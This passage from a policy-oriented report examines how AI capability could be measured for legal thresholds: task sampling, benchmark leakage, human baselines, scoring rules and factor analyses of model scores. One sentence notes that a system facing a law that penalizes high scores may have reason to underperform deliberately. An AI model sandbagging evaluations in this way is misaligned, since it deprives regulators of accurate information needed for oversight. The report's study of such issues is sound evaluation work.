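| Highest score in 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matches professionals on 84.9 percent of the digital tasks in GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that the model does so on 6.3 percent of those in the Remote Labor Index. Under a law that refers to "most tasks", a prosecutor would cite GDPval and the defense would cite the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference comes from the graders' standards and the tools the model had, but the choice of tasks also matters a great deal, and the statutory wording gives no basis for preferring either set.

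Newer models have no comparable GDPval figure. OpenAI left the test out when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd, since the company's president was announcing the AGI era. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still runs models on GDPval's tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026 with a rating of 1,866, but the ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't measure how many tasks a model does as well as a person.

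Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the names of both tests are too broad, because each test covers only a small part of the remote labor or GDP it is named for. Their more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each comes with a complete brief and only the files it requires, and the system can't ask questions or show a draft. They therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would mean that people delegate more of their work, not that whole jobs are automated. A regulator could reasonably use these tests as evidence about self-contained digital tasks, but not about cognitive tasks in general.

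### No sample can prove "any"

If a law applied to systems that are human-level on *any* cognitive task, in the sense of every one, a single confirmed failure would show that a system falls short. Passes can never prove the opposite unless the evaluator tests the whole universe. Suppose a system fails a fraction f of all tasks. The probability that it passes n random tasks in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

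(1 − f)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. A system that passes 300 random tasks without a failure could still fail 1 percent of the universe. In a universe the size of O\*NET, that is about 188 tasks. Testing 3,000 tasks would lower that to about 19.

Mazeika and colleagues faced the same limit when they checked their own graders. They re-examined 50 random verdicts and found no case where evaluators had wrongly failed an AI system's work. This put an upper bound of 5.8 percent, just under 3/50, on the error rate. The best system's score at the time was only 2.5 percent, so the check could not rule out that graders had missed more successes than they found.

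The bound also assumes 300 independent draws. If the test consists of 30 tasks in ten versions each, and a system that passes one version nearly always passes the other nine, the test provides little more information than 30 tasks would, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. A system with a 1 percent failure rate may also fail every task of one rare kind, which might be the kind that matters.

"Most" is much easier to prove than "any" or "every". If a system passes 165 of 300 random tasks, an evaluator can reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the hypothesis that it would pass no more than half of the tasks in the universe. A drafter who wants a trigger that a regulator can establish in court should therefore avoid "any" and "every".

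### When the test has the wrong mix

These calculations cover only the luck of the draw. A test with the wrong mix of tasks can be much further out. Take a system that passes 98 percent of text tasks and 40 percent of all others, such as tasks with images, sound or physical objects. If 70 percent of the universe is text, the system's true pass rate is

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% = 81%.

If 95 percent of the test is text, the test will report

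0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95%.

With a threshold of 90 percent, the system would pass the test even though its true performance is well below the threshold. Adding more items of the same kind would not fix this. With 10,000 of them, the margin of error would shrink to less than half a point, but the estimate would still be centered on the wrong number.

If the evaluator publishes the results for each type of task, anyone can correct the total by applying the proper weights. But a 300-item test that is 95 percent text has only 15 items of other kinds, so the corrected estimate of 81 percent would have a margin of about 7.5 points either way. The evaluator can reduce this margin with stratified sampling, which divides the universe of tasks into groups, or strata, and draws items at random from each. A 300-item test with 210 text items and 90 others would have a margin of about 3.3 points.

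No weighting can correct for a type of task that the test leaves out entirely. If the test in the example were all text, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 69 percent, if the system failed everything else, to 99 percent, if it passed everything else. The Remote Labor Index has this kind of gap because it leaves out contact with clients. An honest report would give the range or limit its claim to the tasks the test covers.

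The weights can change the verdict. If half the universe were text instead of 70 percent, the same system's true pass rate would be 69 percent. Nobody can measure the correct share of text in "cognitive tasks", because it depends on whether a task counts once, once for every person who does it, or in proportion to what it pays. Publishing the weights before testing at least prevents anybody from choosing them to suit the result, though it also gives companies a specific target for lobbying.

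### How tasks get into a test, and how they leave it

A benchmark usually ends up with the wrong mix of tasks because its developers chose items that were easy to obtain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12.3 percent consisted entirely of items from readily available datasets. Another 27.0 percent relied partly on such items, and only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Items written for one purpose can be misleading when reused for another. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles harder numbers. Professional exams are a similarly poor guide to professional work because, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out (quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant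 Agentic AI Benchmark*, 2025), lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

The remedy is a stratified random draw from the published list, which is expensive because somebody has to write tasks wherever no dataset exists. At GDPval's average of seven hours per task, the human answers to 300 tasks would alone take experts 2,100 hours. Buying finished work is far cheaper. At the $41 per project that Mazeika and colleagues paid, 300 projects would cost about $12,300. But this method only covers work that somebody has already finished and is free to sell, which excludes most of what employees do for their employers.

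Test makers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the one in the answer key. That works for arithmetic but not for a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with an employee. Wang and colleagues think ease of checking is one reason programming dominates the benchmarks and management hardly appears.

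Human graders can judge the other tasks, but this takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work. Automated graders are faster, but the Center for AI Safety found that its own was badly off on new models. After the developers had adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent on the Remote Labor Index, nearly three times the human graders' figure. It did rank the models in roughly the right order, which is useful for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a system has crossed a legal threshold.

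Test makers sometimes choose tasks because models fail them. This helps researchers tell strong models apart, but it seriously biases estimates of the share of the task universe that a model can pass. Suppose an old model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks, and the test makers keep only the 200 it failed. A new model passes 150 of those 200 and all of the other 800. Its true pass rate is 95 percent, but its test score is 75 percent.

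Existing benchmarks favor tasks that models find hard, to varying degrees. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far that moved the tasks from ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index excluded whole categories of writing because models could already do much of it. If writing made up 10 percent of a fuller sample and Claude Fable 5 completed 90 percent of it (both figures are invented), the model's score would rise from 15.8 to about 23 percent. A regulator can avoid this bias by drawing the tasks before any model has tried them and keeping every valid one, but much of the budget then goes to tasks with predictable results.

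Retiring tasks once models pass them has the same effect, only later. As models improve, test makers replace old benchmarks with harder ones, so the average score can stay flat while the models get much better. A composite index can also change its contents between versions. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averaged ten tests in April 2026 and nine by November, so a score of 60 in April may not be equivalent to a 60 in November. For a legal threshold, the retired tasks should stay in the universe with their original weight. The evaluator wouldn't have to run them all, because if a system passes 60 retired tasks drawn at random without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than about 5 percent of the retired group.

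Leakage usually has the opposite effect and raises scores. If test tasks or their answers get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Suppose a system can do 50 percent of the tasks in the universe, but 30 percent of the test items have leaked and it passes all of those. Its score will be 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 50%, or 65 percent, enough to cross a 60 percent threshold. Reused items are especially likely to have leaked because they have been online longer. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI acknowledged concerns about exposure to historical vulnerabilities.

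A model with web access can also find answers during the test. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5 percent of GDPval's public tasks involve something like a forecast for a period that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can look up what happened has a much easier job than the expert who wrote the original.

The usual protection is to keep items secret until the test. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 230 private projects for scoring and publishes only ten as examples. Secrecy is hard to maintain if a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send every task there and the developer could keep a copy. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair, and a company facing criminal penalties would want to see the tasks that its system supposedly passed.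 A regulator could publish each set of tasks after using it so that the company could contest the verdict, but the next round would then need 300 new tasks and, at GDPval's average, another 2,100 hours of expert time to answer them.

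## Testing people and machines under comparable conditions

A machine that passes 240 of 300 sampled tasks may be far ahead of most people or far behind them. To find out which, an evaluator has to give people the same tasks. Their results form a human baseline, and a legal verdict depends on that baseline as much as on the machine's score.

### Building a human baseline

The evaluator first defines the group of people to compare the model with, which the law may not have named. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 68 out of 100 on a reasoning test. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, average 60, and university graduates average 73. Both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The model is then (68 − 60) / 9.5, or 0.84, standard deviations above the average crowdworker and 0.53 below the average graduate, which puts it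 at the 80th percentile of crowdworkers and the 30th percentile of graduates. A company would quote the crowdworker figure when advertising the model and the graduate figure when trying to avoid a ban.

Neither graduates nor non-graduates alone represent adults in general. If 40 percent of adults are graduates, and a model outscores 30 percent of graduates and 85 percent of other adults, it outscores 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 85, or 63, percent of all adults. But if the evaluator advertises for volunteers and 70 percent of those who reply are graduates, the model will outscore only 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 85, or about 47, percent of the sample, and will appear to be below the median. Weighting corrects this by counting each graduate as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, of a person and each non-graduate as 0.6/0.3, or two, people.

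Weighting works only for characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. Volunteers for a reasoning test may like puzzles more than other adults do, and no census table shows how many adults like puzzles. Drawing people at random from a list of addresses reduces this problem, although some of those selected will refuse to take part.

The sample also has to be fairly large. If a machine outscores half of a random sample of n people, the margin of error on that proportion is about 1/√n. That is 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 10 points for 100 and 33 points for nine.

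Long tasks make large samples very expensive. At GDPval's average of seven hours per task, 1,000 people would need 2.1 million hours to do 300 tasks each. The evaluator could instead give each person two tasks, which would take 14,000 hours and yield six or seven answers per task. That is enough to estimate people's average pass rate across the whole set. But no one would have a score for the full set, so the evaluator would need a statistical model to work out the machine's percentile.

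A volunteer in a study has less reason to try than somebody whose career depends on an exam, so evaluators can pay a bonus for right answers and screen out inattentive people. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which following a rule may conflict with a goal, collected seven crowdworkers' decisions on each of 1,200 scenarios. It included dummy scenarios that told workers which option to select, to catch anybody who wasn't reading. Such checks improve the data, but they also remove some of the careless people that any real population includes, so a strict check raises the human baseline. Evaluators can publish the results both with and without the people who failed the check.

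The baseline should include the spread of human scores as well as the average. If people average 70, a machine that scores 75 is at the 95th percentile when the standard deviation is 3 points, but only at the 60th when the standard deviation is 20.

### Baselines in AI research

Most AI benchmarks have no human baseline. Only about a third of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues compared models with people. Existing baselines are often poor. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, cited in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and no reporting of uncertainty.

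Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined how such baselines came about in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Their main case was SuperGLUE, where the best systems of the time outscored people on six of ten language tasks. Those systems are long out of date, but the faults in the human scores are still instructive. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the models answered every item, while people answered only 100, about 3 percent of the test. The people scored 89.0 percent and one leading model scored 92.4 percent. With so few items, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the model's lead could have been luck.

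Some of SuperGLUE's methods overstated how well people performed. For six of the ten tasks, the developers based the human score on the majority answers of five workers, and they admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round. If each worker is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time.

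Other methods probably made people look worse. People earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one reading task. On another, where the pay is unknown, they got 18.2 percent of two-option questions wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low wages explain part of such results. They also found mistakes in the answer keys, which can penalize a person who answers correctly while a model picks up the pattern behind the mistakes. These faults bias the baseline in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct the old figures.

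Small samples are still common. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7 percent from nine participants. Its developers once wrote that people outperformed every model tested, the best of which had scored 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed out the claim. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure), their average would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 1.8-point gap would be too small to show whether people or the best model did better.

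Experts often serve as the human reference on tests where ordinary people would score close to zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists average about 70 percent, according to Romero and colleagues. A model that scores 75 percent has beaten the average specialist, a much stronger result than beating the average adult. *AGIEval* (2023) took its questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT and used the exams' candidates as the reference, reporting both the average and the top 1 percent. But people who sit the LSAT want to go to law school, so the average candidate doesn't represent adults in general.

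*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers. It paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same time and computing budget as the machines. At least two people attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline. This sets the standard above a typical expert, because the better of two people drawn at random is, on average, at the 67th percentile of the group, and the best of four is at the 80th. A law that compared machines with "the expert baseline" would therefore get stricter whenever the evaluator hired more experts per task.

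Romero and colleagues suggest adjusting results from imperfect samples to represent the world's population. They give a language model a test question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. The model then estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's success rates from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On a public set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, against about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. The adjustment made matters worse on an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, where the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7, against about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

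The last step, from a sample to all of humanity, has no such check because nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population. The method may be useful to researchers with no better data. In court, another weakness would be that one AI model had helped set the standard for another.

Better reporting would cost much less than better sampling. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test or, if there was no human test, explain why.

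### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The most complete plan for comparing machines with a broad sample of people comes from Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science:

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text, for example counting objects in a scene |
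| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills from study, practice or watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information, and discarding what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
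| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Unlike CHC theory, the framework doesn't treat processing speed as a separate ability, because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues would still measure response times throughout. They judge a system only by what it can do, regardless of the mechanism it uses. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some things that most people can.

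Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and then plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The format should vary, because a system may be good at multiple-choice questions in general rather than at the ability being tested. The tasks should also vary in how hard people find them, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

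For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the US means a high-school diploma. They want a wide range of people but also abilities that usually require schooling. The education rule raises the standard by an amount that varies by country. If 10 percent of adults lack the qualification and all of them would score below the median of the others, that median is the 55th percentile of all adults. Where half of adults lack it, the same rule could put the threshold at the 75th percentile.

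The finished profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. One above the median on all ten would, in the paper's words, match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, as assumed earlier, only about 9 percent of people are below the median on all ten, so a system exactly at the median throughout would match only those people on every faculty.

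A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anybody in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer this test to one that requires beating the best person on each faculty, because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate. They would also want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion from such a result, since even a good sample misses some of the range of human ability.

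Most of this was still a plan when the paper came out in March 2026. The taxonomy is complete enough to use, but the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They were working with academics on private tests to fill those gaps. The human sample is likely to be the most expensive part, especially for learning, where a realistic test might last for weeks.

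### Norms go out of date

Human baselines go out of date because people's test performance changes over time. During the 20th century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries by about three IQ points a decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Better schooling, health and nutrition are among the likely causes. In a few countries, including Norway, scores have since fallen.

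IQ tests set the average of the norm sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If a regulator uses 20-year-old norms and scores have been rising at three points a decade, the average adult today would score 106. A machine that scores 103 would be at the 58th percentile of the norm sample but only the 42nd percentile of people alive now, so it would count as human-level only under the old norms. Where scores have been falling, old norms would understate how well a machine performs relative to people today.

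A law could fix the comparison to adults tested in a particular year. Developers could then plan for a stable threshold, but "human" would increasingly mean people of the past. Testing new samples of people regularly would keep the comparison current, but could change whether an unchanged machine meets the threshold. If people stopped doing mental arithmetic because machines did it for them, the average human score might fall far enough for an old model to count as superhuman.

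The age of the test takers also matters. IQ tests usually compare people with others of their own age, but a machine has no relevant age. Older adults tend to have larger vocabularies and slower reactions, so a sample aged 18 to 30 would set a higher standard for speed and a lower one for vocabulary than a sample of all adults.

### Conditions to match or disclose

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. This is a good rule, but some conditions are hard to equalize, and others can favor one side even when they are the same for both.

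Time limits affect people and machines very differently. The UK Biobank reasoning test, one of the tests Romero and colleagues use, allows two minutes for 13 questions. Many people run out of time, while a fast model can finish all 13 in seconds. If both get two minutes, the machine's score reflects its speed as well as its reasoning ability. Removing the limit would separate speed from reasoning, but the existing human scores would no longer apply, so the evaluator would have to test people again.

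Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test meant to measure memory, where a system that can search the internet shows only that it can search. The people it competes against should at least have the same access. Access to AI is a special case because a person who can consult the machine under test can copy its answers, so a sensible person should rarely do worse than the machine alone. *TasteVal* let its human experts use the same AI model as the machines to write code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. For a legal threshold, "human" probably has to mean a person without AI help, which requires supervision now that anybody taking a test at home can ask a chatbot.

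Models usually start each question with no memory of the last, while people remember the instructions and get better with practice. But a model may have access to a whole 200-page document throughout, while a person has to remember the beginning by the time they reach the end. An evaluator could let people take notes and let the machine keep its earlier work, then report how much each change affects the scores. Models also receive text directly, without having to see it, so Burnell and colleagues propose that a machine should understand a given text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

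Instructions with identical wording may not serve people and models equally well. *GAIN* gave both the same text and changed only how they entered their answers, which is about as close to equal instructions as a study can get. In many tests, though, engineers try dozens of prompts and keep the one that works best, while people get a single set of instructions and nobody checks whether they understand them. If engineers have refined the model's prompt through trial runs, people should have a practice round too. SuperGLUE's workers practiced on 20 or 30 examples for several tasks, and an evaluator can show a model the same examples.

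Added software raises a similar issue. A modern AI system includes instructions, tools and sometimes other models, and the surrounding software, or harness, can determine whether it finishes a task. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when its harness improves, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. If the law covers easily modified systems, as S. 2938 does, the evaluator must test strong harnesses and say which ones they used.

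Cost should include failed attempts and the work of checking them, because nobody can apply a human-cost standard without the full figure. Suppose a system succeeds on 20 percent of attempts, each attempt costs $3 to run, and checking each result takes $10 worth of a person's time. The cost per success is then (3 + 10) / 0.2, or $65, although an advertisement might mention only the $3.

Under a law that penalizes high scores, a system or its developer may also have reason to underperform.

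### Humanity's First Exam

The number of attempts has a particularly large effect, even on very easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues introduced a test of 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 24, 2026) and ran 18 models on it. One question asks how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

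The researchers started from AI failures that people had shared on social media and grouped them under 23 narrow skills, 20 of which are in the final test. They wrote new questions for each skill and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that anybody could answer it with common sense or perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

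The finished test has 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 families combine text with images and 57 are text only, and that 432 of the 544 questions are private. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, adds that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models could not use web search or code.

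On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. They scored 100 percent when they had four tries at each question and got credit for a family of four questions if they answered each one correctly at least once. Kelly and colleagues then gave a model credit for a family only if it answered all four questions correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all. Under this rule, the top five averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent.

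Astra's scores also imply that its errors cluster in a few families. It was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70 percent of the time (0.978<sup>16</sup>), but it did so 92.4 percent of the time. Knowing this helps users, who can avoid a predictable weakness more easily than a random one.

Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A regulator who allowed unlimited reasoning time would therefore help a system much more on some abilities than on others.

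According to Faisal, only four people tried the original questions, at least three of them answered each one correctly, and they averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had chosen questions that people get right and that some earlier model had got wrong. Because of that selection, neither the human score nor the models' scores estimate performance on easy questions in general.

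The raters' 90.8 percent on one attempt is also not comparable to the models' 85.8 percent on sixteen. If people's errors were random slips, someone who is right 90.8 percent of the time would get 16 in a row right only 21 percent of the time. If each person either understood a family of questions or didn't, the figure would stay near 91 percent. The true figure is probably in between, but measuring it would mean asking people the same sort of question 16 times, and they would get bored or remember their earlier answers. Using related questions, like those in each family, would at least make the repetition less obvious.

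### Best performance or dependable performance

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a verdict. Take a system that has a 60 percent chance of solving any task on each independent try, and a person who always solves 70 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest:

| Rule | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 60% | 70% |
| At least one success in four tries | 97% | 70% |
| Success on all four tries | 13% | 70% |

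Real people are less consistent than this, but the system would still look superhuman under one rule and incompetent under another. The phrase "match or exceed" in S. 2938 is compatible with either rule.

For a ban on dangerous systems, the best performance is probably the more relevant one. A system that can break into a given computer network on one attempt in ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The intruder knows when a try has worked, and failed tries may have no consequences. The evaluator should still limit the number of tries. A success should count only if the system or its user could recognize it, because a right answer among 1,000 wrong ones is of little use to anybody who can't tell them apart.

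For a law about replacing workers or putting machines in charge of something important, dependable performance matters more. Rojas points out that small error rates compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them, so a fair test has to let both people and machines check their work.

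A regulator could publish all three scores and specify which one triggers the law. The people in the baseline would then have to follow the same rule. With GDPval-length tasks, collecting four human attempts at each of 300 tasks would take 8,400 hours instead of 2,100, and the second attempt would need a new version of each task so that people couldn't repeat their first answer from memory. To limit the cost, the regulator could give both people and machines repeated attempts on a random subset of the tasks and a single attempt on the rest.

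## What factor analyses of AI scores have found

People's scores on different mental tests correlate, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short battery. If AI systems' scores correlate in the same way, a regulator could test a few abilities and estimate the rest. Otherwise, it would have to test every ability the law covers. Since 2023, several teams have investigated this by applying factor analysis, the method behind *g* and CHC theory, to AI models' benchmark scores.

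### From a table of scores to factors

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlates every pair of columns. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Logic | Algebra | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
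| Law | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| History | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model. The four benchmarks get equal weights here because each has the same pattern of correlations with the others. With equal weights, the component's eigenvalue, which measures its size, is the total of any row of the correlation table: 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8. The table's eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so this component accounts for 2.8/4, or 70 percent, of the variation in scores.

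The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. It contrasts reasoning with knowledge, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, so it accounts for 20 percent of the variation. One of the last two components contrasts logic with algebra, the other contrasts law with history, and each accounts for 5 percent.

All four benchmarks have loadings (correlations with the component) of √0.70, or 0.84, on the first component. On the second, the reasoning benchmarks load at 0.45 and the knowledge benchmarks at −0.45. Analysts name the components themselves by judging what the tests with high loadings have in common, so two analysts can describe the same numbers differently.

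Researchers also have to decide how many components to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variation than a single test does. In the example, it keeps one. If reasoning and knowledge correlated at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first two eigenvalues would be 2.4 and 1.2, and the rule would keep two. Parallel analysis, a stricter method, generates random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue in 95 percent of them. Random tables with few rows can produce large eigenvalues by chance, so this standard is harder to meet in small samples. Other methods compare how closely different numbers of factors reproduce the observed correlations.

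Principal components divide up all the variation in the scores, including each test's quirks and errors. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates those out. It assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f its standing on each factor, L the table of loadings and e whatever is specific to each test. The two methods give different percentages for the same data. If four tests all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and accounts for 62.5 percent of the variation. A single factor with a loading of √0.5 on every test reproduces the same correlations exactly but accounts for only 50 percent. Some studies instead give a factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common, which makes the figure larger because it leaves e out of the total.

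### One factor or several

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 GPT-3-era language models on 27 tasks. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). They settled on three using a method that weighs closeness of fit against the number of factors. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the three factors together accounted for 82 percent of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, which would be odd if all the tasks measured one ability. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

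There were barely more AI models than tasks, and the three-factor model fit the data poorly. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same factors. However, two versions of InstructGPT scored more than three standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, and no other AI model scored much more than one above. Those two account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor may largely reflect how they differed from the other 27.

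Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public repository and kept 591, discarding the rest mainly because those models were too similar to others. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. They expected to find a factor for each ability, with a general factor above the four.

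That model failed because it gave two of the four factors negative variances, which are impossible. Some of the correlations suggest why. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with one of the reading tests and at only 0.45 with another test of fluid reasoning. Either the tests were matched to the wrong abilities or AI models' abilities don't group the way human abilities do.

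Ilić and Gignac's final model has a general factor, which accounts for 66 percent of the variation, and one smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They reached it after trying other models and adding three links between pairs of similar tests, so it needs confirmation in a new sample. The choice of method also affects the percentage. The average correlation of 0.73 implies that a first principal component would account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75 percent, of the variation in the same scores.

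According to Ilić and Gignac, people's scores on tests of different abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. They give several reasons why the figures for models might be higher. The tests given to models were long, with a median of 300 items, and scores on long tests contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and people's scores on verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. On short tests with similar content, the correlations for models and people may be fairly close.

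Ilić and Gignac call their result "artificial general ability" and avoid the word intelligence. They think a test of intelligence has to use new problems, and language models may have already learned much of the material in these tests. The general factor might then measure achievement, meaning how much a model has learned in training.

Studies with newer models mostly find one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, to 0.94 for the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in scores, calculated as the average of the ten squared loadings.

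*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) uses the same firm's leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. The main analysis covers the 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explains 79 percent of the variation. Its eigenvalue is 9.53, while random data would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to count as a second component. The two results agree closely, but they come from the same source and use overlapping benchmarks, so they don't independently confirm each other.

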